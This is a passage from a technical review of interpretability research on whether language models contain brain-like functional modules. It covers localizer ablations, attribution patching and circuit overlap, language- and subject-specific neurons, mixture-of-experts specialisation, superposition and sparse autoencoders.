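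None of these models had more than 13 billion parameters, so the division might appear only in larger ones. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the most active units according to each localizer and, as controls, the same number of the least active units and random sets of units. Across six sets of questions about mathematics or other people's beliefs, removing the most active units did not do significantly more damage than removing the controls. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing units picked out by the arithmetic localizer harmed performance on all three theory of mind tests more than removing those picked out by the theory of mind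 localizer.

These failures are evidence against the localizers at least as much as against the idea of modules. Taking the top 1% always produces a set of units, even if the contrast is meaningless, and ranking more than 100,000 units using only ten stories of each kind is very noisy.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use some of the same units for reasoning about minds and for pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. Brain imaging suggests that the two partly share a network in people. The researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items modelled on those in brain-imaging studies, covering false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games and moral responsibility, and built eight localizers from them. They selected only units with a statistically significant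 difference in response, up to 1% of the total, and zeroed them in 20 models.

Averaged over models and localizers, zeroing the units lowered accuracy on both kinds of task more than zeroing an equal number of the least responsive units did. It did not reliably lower scores on general language tests, but the loss on pragmatics was not reliably larger than the loss on those tests, so the experiment does not establish that the units are specific to social tasks. The units from the more successful localizers also mattered about as much for keeping track of objects in boxes as for tasks about people. A false-belief story typically involves an object that somebody moves while a character is away, so a general mechanism for tracking objects could explain much of the result. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive". Three of the eight localizers produced most of the effect, and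 these did not include the ones based on conversation, which should have been closest to pragmatics.

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used independent component analysis instead of contrasts to find groups of neurons that are active together. Neuroscientists use the same method to find such groups of voxels in brain scans. In Qwen2.5-3B, one group of neurons recurred 64 times in samples of computer code and never in news, encyclopedia articles or mathematics, while another recurred in all four. Such groups were harder to match across texts in larger models.

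### Attribution patching

Attribution patching starts from pairs of inputs with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". Copying one neuron's activity from the second input into a run on the first would show how much that neuron contributes to the choice of "are". In a large model, doing this for each neuron separately would take more than a million runs. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once:

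aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the activity of neuron i on the original and alternative inputs, L measures how much higher the model scores the original answer than the alternative one, and ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes with that neuron's activity. Two ordinary runs give all the activities, and one backward pass (the calculation used to adjust the weights during training) gives all the rates.

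If a neuron has an activity of 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and L rises by 0.4 for each unit of its activity, its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that detected the plural but had no influence on the verb would score 0, because L would not change with its activity. A neuron with the same activity on both inputs also scores 0, however important it is to the model's output, so the method may leave out much of what the model uses to recognise English words.

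The formula assumes that the effect is linear in the neuron's activity, so it can be inaccurate. Suppose a neuron's activity z is 2 on the original input and 0 on the alternative, and L equals ReLU(z − 1). Replacing 2 with 0 lowers L from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. At z = 2, L changes at a rate of 1 per unit of z, so the formula gives 2 × 1 = 2. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the rate over points between the two inputs. The rate is 0 for half of the distance and 1 for the other half, so the average is ½ and the estimate is 2 × ½ = 1, which matches the true effect.

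### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues used this refinement to score the connections between a model's components. For a connection from component u to component v, they multiplied the change in u's output by the rate at which the result depends on v's input. They then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that could do most of the task alone. They measured this with a quantity called faithfulness,

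F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the whole model's score on the task. To get m_C, they ran the model with activity from the alternative input everywhere outside the circuit, and to get m_∅ they used the alternative input throughout. If the three scores are m = 5, m_C = 3.5 and m_∅ = −5, then F = 8.5/10 = 0.85, which was their minimum for a circuit.

Researchers compared five "formal" tasks, which test whether language has the right form, with five "functional" ones, which use language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. The formal tasks included choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks included naming a country's capital, picking a year later than a given one, and remembering which object was in which box. The five models tested had between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

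If these models had a counterpart of the language network, the formal circuits should have overlapped heavily with one another and very little with the functional ones. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. An algorithm that grouped tasks by overlap did not separate the formal tasks from the functional ones. The largest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are nearly the same task.

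Functional circuits may include some language machinery because the model has to read the question. Hanna and colleagues tested this with symbolic arithmetic and the repetition of random tokens, two tasks that involve no sentences. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. All the circuits shared a chain of connections between MLP layers that ran through the whole depth of the model. Leaving out this chain cut the circuits' size by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

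The researchers found a clearer division between formal and functional tasks when they ran one task's circuit on another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks. Between a formal and a functional task, it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping the tasks by this measure put all five formal tasks together. The division was even clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or from neurons.

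The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11, whether those 20 account for most of the circuits' performance or almost none of it. Faithfulness depends on how much the shared connections contribute, so it is better evidence of shared function. But a faithfulness of 0.11 is far below 0.85, and a circuit for one language task mostly fails at another. The formal circuits resemble one another more than they resemble the functional ones, but they do not form a common language system.

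### Forty-six tasks in larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda made a larger comparison using 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a network in the human brain. There were 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 about the physical world and 9 about people. One physical task was to determine whether a surface such as charcoal absorbs or reflects light, and one social task was to determine how someone feels after winning or losing a competition. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters and were released in 2024 and early 2025. The researchers used only problems for which a model answered both versions correctly.

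For each task, Han and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons by their attribution scores at the last token before the answer and kept the top 0.1% (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). The sets for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and the difference appeared in all six models. The neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, although many language neurons were also in the early layers.

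The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. These groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. This is strong agreement, but the algorithm had to produce exactly four groups, so the score does not show that the models have four divisions rather than three or seven.

Because attribution scores are only estimates, Han and colleagues also ran counterfactual ablations for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, replacing the activity of one task's top neurons while the model worked on the other task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table shows the losses for each domain in percentage points.

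| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss on its own tasks from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

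Language separates very clearly from the other domains in both directions, and formal reasoning almost as clearly. Social reasoning separates least clearly. Removing the social-reasoning neurons lowered performance on social tasks by 7.9 points, while removing other domains' neurons lowered it by 3.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. The overall averages look stronger partly because formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. Weighting each domain equally would reduce the average within-domain loss from 25.9 points to 19.1.

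In a free-writing example, Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model reached the right physical conclusions but made grammatical mistakes. It wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when they instead set the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons to zero.

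This differs greatly from the near-total collapse that AlKhamissi and colleagues observed, probably because the two studies removed different components. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with strings of non-words, which differ in almost everything that makes text intelligible, whereas Han and colleagues compared paired sentences that differ in a single feature, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Attribution patching does not pick out neurons that behave the same way on both sentences in a pair. Han and colleagues also measured scores only at the last token, so they would miss neurons that act earlier in the prompt. Their language neurons seem to help choose the right form of the next word, which is only a small part of understanding language.

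### Whether the tasks merely look alike

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which could produce overlap even if the reasoning had nothing in common. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It scored 77% on the language tasks but only 3% to 9% on the other domains, where guessing would give 25%, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neuron sets separated language from everything else but did not reliably separate the three kinds of reasoning.

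Han and colleagues conclude that the finer divisions depend on a model's ability to solve the tasks and do not come from the wording alone. The comparison only partly supports this, because attribution patching has little to measure in a model that barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem. The neuron sets in such a model might look disorganised even if wording did cause the groups in larger models.

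In a second, more direct test, the researchers replaced the neuron overlaps with four measures of prompt similarity and ran the same sorting algorithm. Similarity in wording gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.12. Two measures of meaning, one based on individual words and the other on whole sentences, gave 0.36 and 0.39, and the initial token representations in Qwen2.5-32B gave 0.04. All were well below the 0.78 from neuron overlap. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each measure, though the effect was much smaller with the sentence measure (0.14) than with the others (0.38 to 0.47).

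Shared vocabulary is therefore not enough to explain the groups, but shared format may still contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks have the same layout, with two solved examples before the question. Most arithmetic tasks and many coding tasks have numbers as answers, so neurons in late layers that help produce a number could contribute to both kinds of task without doing any of the reasoning.

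### What an overlap of 12.9% means

Overlap is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons in both sets combined. With 1,311 neurons in each set, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 300 neurons, or 23% of each set. An overlap of 3.0% means that two tasks in different domains share about 76, or 6%. Two random sets would share one or two. The domains are clearly distinct but not isolated, and more than three-quarters of a task's top neurons are typically missing from the set for another task in the same domain.

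The ablations show that the shared neurons matter, but an average over pairs of tasks is compatible with two arrangements. Nearly all the tasks in a domain might use the same core of neurons, with the remaining neurons specific to each task. Alternatively, addition might share some neurons with multiplication, and multiplication might share others with computer code, without any neurons serving all three. Only the first arrangement would amount to a module for formal reasoning.

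The separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers keep. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected between random sets of the same size.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap in the same domain | Overlap in different domains | Overlap of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
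| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Tasks in different domains share almost as many of their top 5% of neurons as tasks in the same domain do, and chance explains only about a quarter of this overlap. Ablation gave a similar result in Qwen2.5-32B, where removing the top 5% lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains. A small number of highly specific neurons thus accounts for much of the division between domains, while several domains share a larger group of less specific neurons.

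Some of these losses come from spoofing, because the replacement activity is taken from the alternative problem and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average activity instead, again in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains were even smaller, so the separation remains. But a loss of only 1.8 points means that the model's physical reasoning depends little on the neurons most important to it.

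The comparison with the brain is also indirect. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on earlier research into each brain network, without scanning anyone themselves, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested in brains. Judging whether a remark is appropriate plausibly engages the theory of mind network, but this is a prediction. Formal reasoning is especially hard to match to a brain network, because the multiple demand network responds to almost any difficult task and overlaps with the brain's regions for physical reasoning. A model that cleanly separates arithmetic from physical reasoning might therefore be more sharply divided than the brain. The results show that the models' divisions follow the categories psychologists use, which is a weaker finding than showing that they follow the brain's divisions.

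### Why the two circuit studies differ

Hanna and colleagues found no unified language system, whereas Han and colleagues report a modular organisation like the brain's. Both found similar amounts of overlap among language tasks, with a median of 0.15 between formal tasks in the first study and an average of 0.099 between language tasks in the second. The studies differ much more in the overlap between language tasks and other tasks, which was 0.11 in the first and 0.010 in the second.

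The cut-off probably explains much of this. Hanna and colleagues had to include enough connections for a circuit to do the task alone, which averaged between 0.7% and 3% of the total, depending on the task. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of neurons. When they kept the top 5%, their overall figures became 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to Hanna and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.11.

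The studies also counted different things. Hanna and colleagues counted connections in circuits, which must run from the input to the output and so include general machinery that many tasks need. Han and colleagues counted only neurons inside MLP layers, at a single token, and left out attention heads. They also kept only neurons that favoured the correct answer, while Hanna and colleagues included connections that worked against it. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with neurons and still found little overlap among language tasks, but their "neurons" were the individual numbers that components write to the residual stream, one step after the MLP neurons that Han and colleagues studied.

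The second study's choice of tasks made a clearer division more likely. Five of its eight language tasks concern agreement, the one area of grammar in which Kryvosheieva and colleagues found extensive sharing, and its formal reasoning tasks include the same sums in digits and in words. Hanna and colleagues chose more varied tasks. Their functional group combines recalling facts, comparing numbers and following a situation. The brain may not handle these in one network either, so the low overlap within that group is not evidence against a brain-like division.

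Both studies used the same formula for overlap, but they disabled opposite parts of the model. Hanna and colleagues disabled everything outside one task's circuit, which tests whether that circuit is sufficient for another task. Han and colleagues disabled only one task's neurons, which tests whether another task needs them. Both tests separated language from other abilities more clearly than Hanna and colleagues' overlap measurements did.

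Model size could matter too, since the largest model in the first study had 8 billion parameters and the smallest in the second had 24 billion. But the six larger models show no sign of a trend with size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains was 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 5.9 in one model with 32 billion, 3.5 at 70 billion, and 4.3 at 123 billion.

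## Which differences in training data produce dedicated units

The reasoning domains that Han and colleagues separated in large language models all use mostly English text. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found no units strongly dedicated to academic subjects in three models, although the same models had dedicated units for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Their explanation is that units specialise only where parts of the training text use different tokens, as Chinese and English do but biology and physics mostly don't.

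### Four subjects and four kinds of text

Armstrong and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 neurons in their MLP layers. The four subjects were quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For each unit, they averaged the size of its activity (ignoring the sign) over all the tokens in a domain, then calculated the domain's share:

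σ_d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

Here M_d is the unit's average activity in domain d. A unit with no preference has a 25% share for each domain. A unit counted as strongly selective if one domain's share exceeded 60%, meaning its average activity in that domain was more than 4.5 times its average across the other three domains.

No unit passed this threshold for any subject, and 99% of units had a top share of 38.8% or less. A linear classifier could still identify the subject of a question from the models' activity with over 85% accuracy. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of units passed.

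The researchers then tested whether the models needed their selective units. They first excluded the 0.1% of units with the highest overall activity, because removing those harms performance in every domain. For each domain, they zeroed the 2% of units with the highest share and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing the same number of random units. For languages and code, they measured damage as how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

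| Model | Units above 60% for a language or code | Rise in loss on the matching domain | Rise in loss on other domains | Change in maths score without code units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.01 | −17.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.06 | −24.0 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.01 | −16.0 points |

All the changes in loss are relative to random masking. A rise of 1 means that the probability the model gives the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7. The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the loss rose by 8.58, so the probability fell by a factor of about 5,000. Zeroing the same units raised the loss on English by only 0.013.

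The researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions in each subject. Removing a subject's units lowered accuracy in that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, and in the other subjects by 3 to 8. Subjects are separated much less cleanly than languages, though Armstrong and colleagues overstate this when they call the pattern flat. Removing the units for elementary science lowered accuracy in every subject.

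Removing the code units lowered scores on 150 maths word problems, written in English, much more than removing the English units did, so the code units are not a module for code alone. They may carry out a kind of step-by-step calculation used in both code and maths.

The units dedicated to English and code were spread fairly evenly through the layers, while those dedicated to Spanish and Chinese were concentrated in the final ones. Within layers, selective units were so mixed with the rest that every block of 128 consecutive units contained at least one. This is a problem for engineers who want to compress a model block by block, but it is not evidence against the units forming a functional module.

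### Different tokens or different computations

Armstrong and colleagues attribute dedicated units to the way training adjusts weights. Chinese text mainly changes the weights that help predict Chinese, and over billions of tokens some units come to serve Chinese almost exclusively. Biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so they keep changing the same weights.

However, the domain share itself favours this conclusion, because it is higher for domains in which nearly every token is distinctive. For example, a unit might have an activity of 1 for biological terms and 0.1 for everything else. If one token in ten in a biology question is a biological term, the unit's average activity is 0.19 in biology and 0.1 in each of the three other subjects. Its share for biology is then 0.19/0.49, or 39%, so it fails the test even though it detects only biology. A unit with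 an activity of 1 for Chinese characters and 0.1 for everything else has a share of 1/1.3, or 77%, for Chinese text if every token there is a Chinese character.

The researchers also used different masking tests, measuring next-token loss on long passages for languages but accuracy on short questions for subjects. A model that can no longer produce common Chinese characters will have a very high loss on Chinese text, however well it still processes the meaning. Measuring next-token loss on long passages for subjects too would make the comparison fairer.

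The maths result is hard to explain with an account based on tokens, since word problems in English should then depend more on English units than on code units. Shared digits and symbols might explain some of the effect, but shared computation is at least as plausible. Han and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute to the right answer and separated three kinds of reasoning within English, which also favours computation over tokens. Armstrong and colleagues accept that such methods may find units that theirs misses.

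Nobody varied the training data in these experiments, and Armstrong and colleagues could only presume what text the models were trained on. Removing the Chinese units lowered Llama's maths score by 10.0 points and Qwen's by 1.3, but raised Mistral's by 0.7. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to different amounts of Chinese mathematics in the training text. But Qwen's score fell less than Llama's, even though Qwen comes from a Chinese company, Alibaba, and was presumably trained on more Chinese mathematics. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same text, but write the biology text in its own set of tokens for one copy.

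### Units for particular languages

Other researchers disagree about whether models need their language-specific units. LAPE, a common method for finding these units, measures how often a unit is active in each language and scales these frequencies to add up to 1. It then calculates their entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), which is low if the unit is active mostly in one or a few languages. For three languages, scaled frequencies of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while equal frequencies give 1.10.

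*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) tested whether Llama-2-7B needed the units that LAPE selects. It also tested its own method, which traces the model's output backwards to estimate how much each unit contributed. The method selects units whose contributions are concentrated in a few inputs in one language but not in other languages. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives 25%.

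| Units set to zero | English test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 37.2% |
| English units, chosen by activity (LAPE) | 45.8% | 37.1% |
| Vietnamese units, chosen by activity (LAPE) | 45.5% | 38.3% |
| English units, chosen by contribution | 34.8% | 28.1% |
| Vietnamese units, chosen by contribution | 35.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, same number as for English | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| Random, same number as for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 36.0% |

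Removing the units chosen by activity had less effect than removing random ones. Removing those chosen by contribution had a much larger effect, but it was not specific to one language. Removing the "Vietnamese" units lowered the English score almost as much as removing the "English" units did. Removing the "Chinese" units lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8 points and the Chinese score by only 1.6. Le and Li describe the units as selective but not exclusive, which overstates the selectivity of the Chinese set.

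Armstrong and colleagues also chose units by activity, yet removing them had very large effects. The type of test probably explains much of the difference. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that zeroing LAPE units clearly worsened next-token prediction but hardly affected a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In Llama 3.1, accuracy on the Vietnamese version of that test fell only from 80.5% to 79.8%. Accuracy often fell much more when the answer was a phrase instead of a label. In Chinese, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 33%.

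Language units may therefore matter more for producing a language than for reasoning in it. That would fit the concentration of Spanish and Chinese units in the final layers, close to the output. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) makes the related proposal that some units move activity between language-specific regions of activity space and a region that languages share. Some of these units serve one language, while others serve several related ones.

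### Dividing every unit into groups

Researchers can also look for groups without naming the domains in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted the units and the text samples of three Qwen2.5 models at the same time. Their method tries to give each group of units a matching group of samples on which those units are especially active. It maximises the product ξ × B, where ξ is the average activity over all pairs of a unit and a sample in the same group, and

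B = K / [1/(|U₁||S₁|) + … + 1/(|U_K||S_K|)].

K is the number of groups, and |U₁| and |S₁| are the numbers of units and samples in the first group. The algorithm moves each unit to the group that raises the product most, does the same for each sample, and repeats both steps until no unit or sample changes group.

The method assumes that every unit and every sample belongs to exactly one group, and the researchers choose the number of groups, K. It therefore cannot show that a model has no modules, or that most units serve several. B is also higher when the groups are similar in size. If four units and four samples form two groups with two of each, B = 2/(¼ + ¼) = 4. If one group has three of each and the other has one, B = 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8, so this division scores higher only if its average activity is more than 2.2 times as high.

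When the number of groups was set to 10, one group responded mainly to programming. Raising the number to 20 split it into smaller groups, including one for analysing and debugging code. In the 7B model, a classifier given only the average activity of ten groups classified 75% of samples correctly, compared with 71% for groups from a standard clustering algorithm. A language model named the groups from samples that activated them strongly, so the names would be expected to be readable.

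These groups do not contradict the absence of subject units in Armstrong and colleagues' study. Yu and colleagues rescaled every unit's activity to the same average and spread, so a unit whose activity varies only between 0.50 and 0.52 counts as much as one that varies between 0 and 1. They also evaluated the groups by activity and classification rather than ablation, which showed that the groups are selective but not whether the network needs them.

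### What experts specialise in

Many recent language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of a single large one. For each token, a router gives every expert a weight and uses only the few with the highest weights. If it picks experts 1 and 2, the layer's output is p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x), where x is the token's activity, E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the experts' outputs, and p₁ and p₂ are their weights. Designers don't assign roles to the experts, but training usually penalises the router for overusing a few of them.

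Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that experts hardly specialise by topic. In three models, the sets of most-used experts for different subjects overlapped by about 0.87, and a "standing committee" of two to five experts received up to 70.5% of the routing weight in a layer. But they normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Armstrong and colleagues had found in a pilot experiment that activity at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt reflects the letter the model is about to answer, not the subject. In the reported examples, suppressing the committee in one layer cut accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%, but without a comparison with suppressing other experts, this does not show that the committee matters more than they do.

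Routing recorded over all tokens suggests that experts specialise, but often by type of word. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in a standard model and obtained clusters such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's activity, which need not match human categories unless training explicitly encourages it.

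In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) propose that experts perform narrow tasks. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues phrases after words such as "and". They tested 30 experts in one model with sentences written to match each expert's supposed task. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that most promoted the expected word. The router did not select it for 80% of the sentences written for other experts.

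A narrow task may be only part of what an expert does. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. Each expert's features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with 16.6 for random features. If an expert had a single topic, its features should have fallen into one cluster. That is a very strict standard, but the result suggests that experts handle mostly unrelated things. Herbst and colleagues based each description on the 20 passages where an expert had its strongest effect, which could make the expert look more coherent than it is.

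Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might lead one expert to handle unrelated topics. First, such topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Second, if a batch of training text covers only a few topics, the penalty for using experts unevenly forces the router to spread each topic over many experts.

Looking inside the experts helps to reconcile these results. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in six models by how much they contributed to a layer's output. They kept the top 6.25% for each domain, such as mathematics, medicine, code or Chinese. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%. Each domain's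 neurons were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other domains.

Token differences do not fully explain this pattern, because most of the gap remained when Zhou and colleagues considered only token types that occur in every domain. Format mattered as well as topic. Multiple-choice and free-response versions of the same kind of material shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

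### The same text with a different training rule

*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) cites earlier work in which experts naturally divided up synthetic data with well-defined clusters, as expected if training data shape specialization. But the data are not the only influence. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained two mixture-of-experts models on the same trillion tokens, with the same architecture and 128 experts per layer. In the standard model, each token could use any expert. In the other, EMO, all the tokens in a document could use only experts from a shared pool, which the router selected by averaging its scores for each expert over the document. Different documents could have different pools. Nobody labelled the topics or assigned experts to them, whereas some other researchers deliberately train experts to match particular brain systems.

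EMO's experts divided text by topic, such as health, US politics and film reviews, while the standard model's experts divided it by type of word. The researchers tested each model with only the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on tests of that subject and the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth left, they lost about 3 and 15 points. The complete models performed similarly, although EMO was slightly worse on several tests, including mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%).

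Both models were trained on the same text, but only the one with the document rule developed groups of experts that could handle a subject largely on their own. This is strong evidence against the claim that dedicated parts form only where the training text uses different tokens. The rule used a division already in the data, because a document usually stays on one topic, but standard training on the same documents did not turn that division into modules.

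## Modules as directions and not as units

Researchers have looked for modules made of discrete units, such as weights, neurons or experts. If a network instead separates two tasks by direction in activation space, every unit can serve both tasks, and ablating any set of units will not disrupt one task without disrupting the other.

### Two signals in two units

Suppose a network needs signal A for one task and signal B for another, and stores them in two units:

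u₁ = (A + B)/√2 and u₂ = (A − B)/√2

The next layer recovers A as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and B as (u₁ − u₂)/√2. For A = 4 and B = 2, unit u₁ has an activity of about 4.24 and u₂ about 1.41. Both units have mixed selectivity, and removing either one makes the recovered values of both A and B wrong.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that carries only A, along which both units rise together, and another that carries only B, along which u₁ rises as u₂ falls. To remove A, an experimenter sets the A coordinate to zero and converts back to unit activities, which become 1.41 and −1.41. The next layer then receives activities that encode A as 0 and B as 2.

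| What the experimenter removes | A (correct: 4) | B (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Unit u₁ | 1 | −1 |
| Unit u₂ | 3 | 3 |
| The direction that carries A | 0 | 2 |
| The direction that carries B | 4 | 0 |

As in the earlier network for sums and differences, only the directions show a double dissociation.

### Superposition

The code above is not an example of superposition, though people often use that word for any code with mixed units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. The directions of the features must overlap, meaning that they are not all at right angles, and a single decoder must still be able to recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. A and B fail the first condition because they are at right angles.

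Overlap is unavoidable when a layer stores more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with strength 2, reading along its own direction gives 2 and reading along each of the others gives −1. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the decoder recovers all three values exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel out, leaving the same activity as when none is present.

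Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. It also makes one feature harder to ablate without affecting others. If only the second feature is present and an experimenter removes the first feature's direction, the reading for the second falls to three-quarters of its proper value, because part of it lay along the removed direction. Two tasks that depend on overlapping features may still be largely separable, but ablating the features for one is likely to impair the other somewhat.

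### Searching for features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activity of a layer. It converts the activity x into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then rebuilds x from them:

z = f(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …). The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second pushes most latents to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each input from a few directions, which are columns of W₂. Researchers hope these columns match the directions the network itself uses for its features.

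The directions that sparse autoencoders find often don't match the true ones when the true ones are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activity from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

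Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on autoencoders whose training they had restricted, for example by keeping every direction within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. On how well a description in words predicted when a latent was active, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts, the restricted ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

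In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited a standard set of tests and reached a similar conclusion. Two of the six scores could get worse as an autoencoder trained, and Chanin recommends abandoning them. Even the most reliable score, which used 113 datasets instead of the 5 in an older version, was of limited use for ranking variants of the same design.

Some of the failures come from the training objective itself. Shi, Li and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with exactly two features. An autoencoder with 1,000 latents achieved a better training score than the best one with two, so the objective can favour splitting a feature into fragments. In a language model, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short" because a latent for that specific word activated instead.

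Whole subspaces may be easier to recover than single directions. Shi, Li and colleagues review work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which many individual latents did not reappear when the researchers trained a second autoencoder, but the unstable latents were concentrated in subspaces that did. This is encouraging for anyone looking for modules as subspaces, but a sparse autoencoder does not identify modules directly, because its training objective concerns features regardless of which tasks need them.

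### Reordering, rotation and bounded linear change

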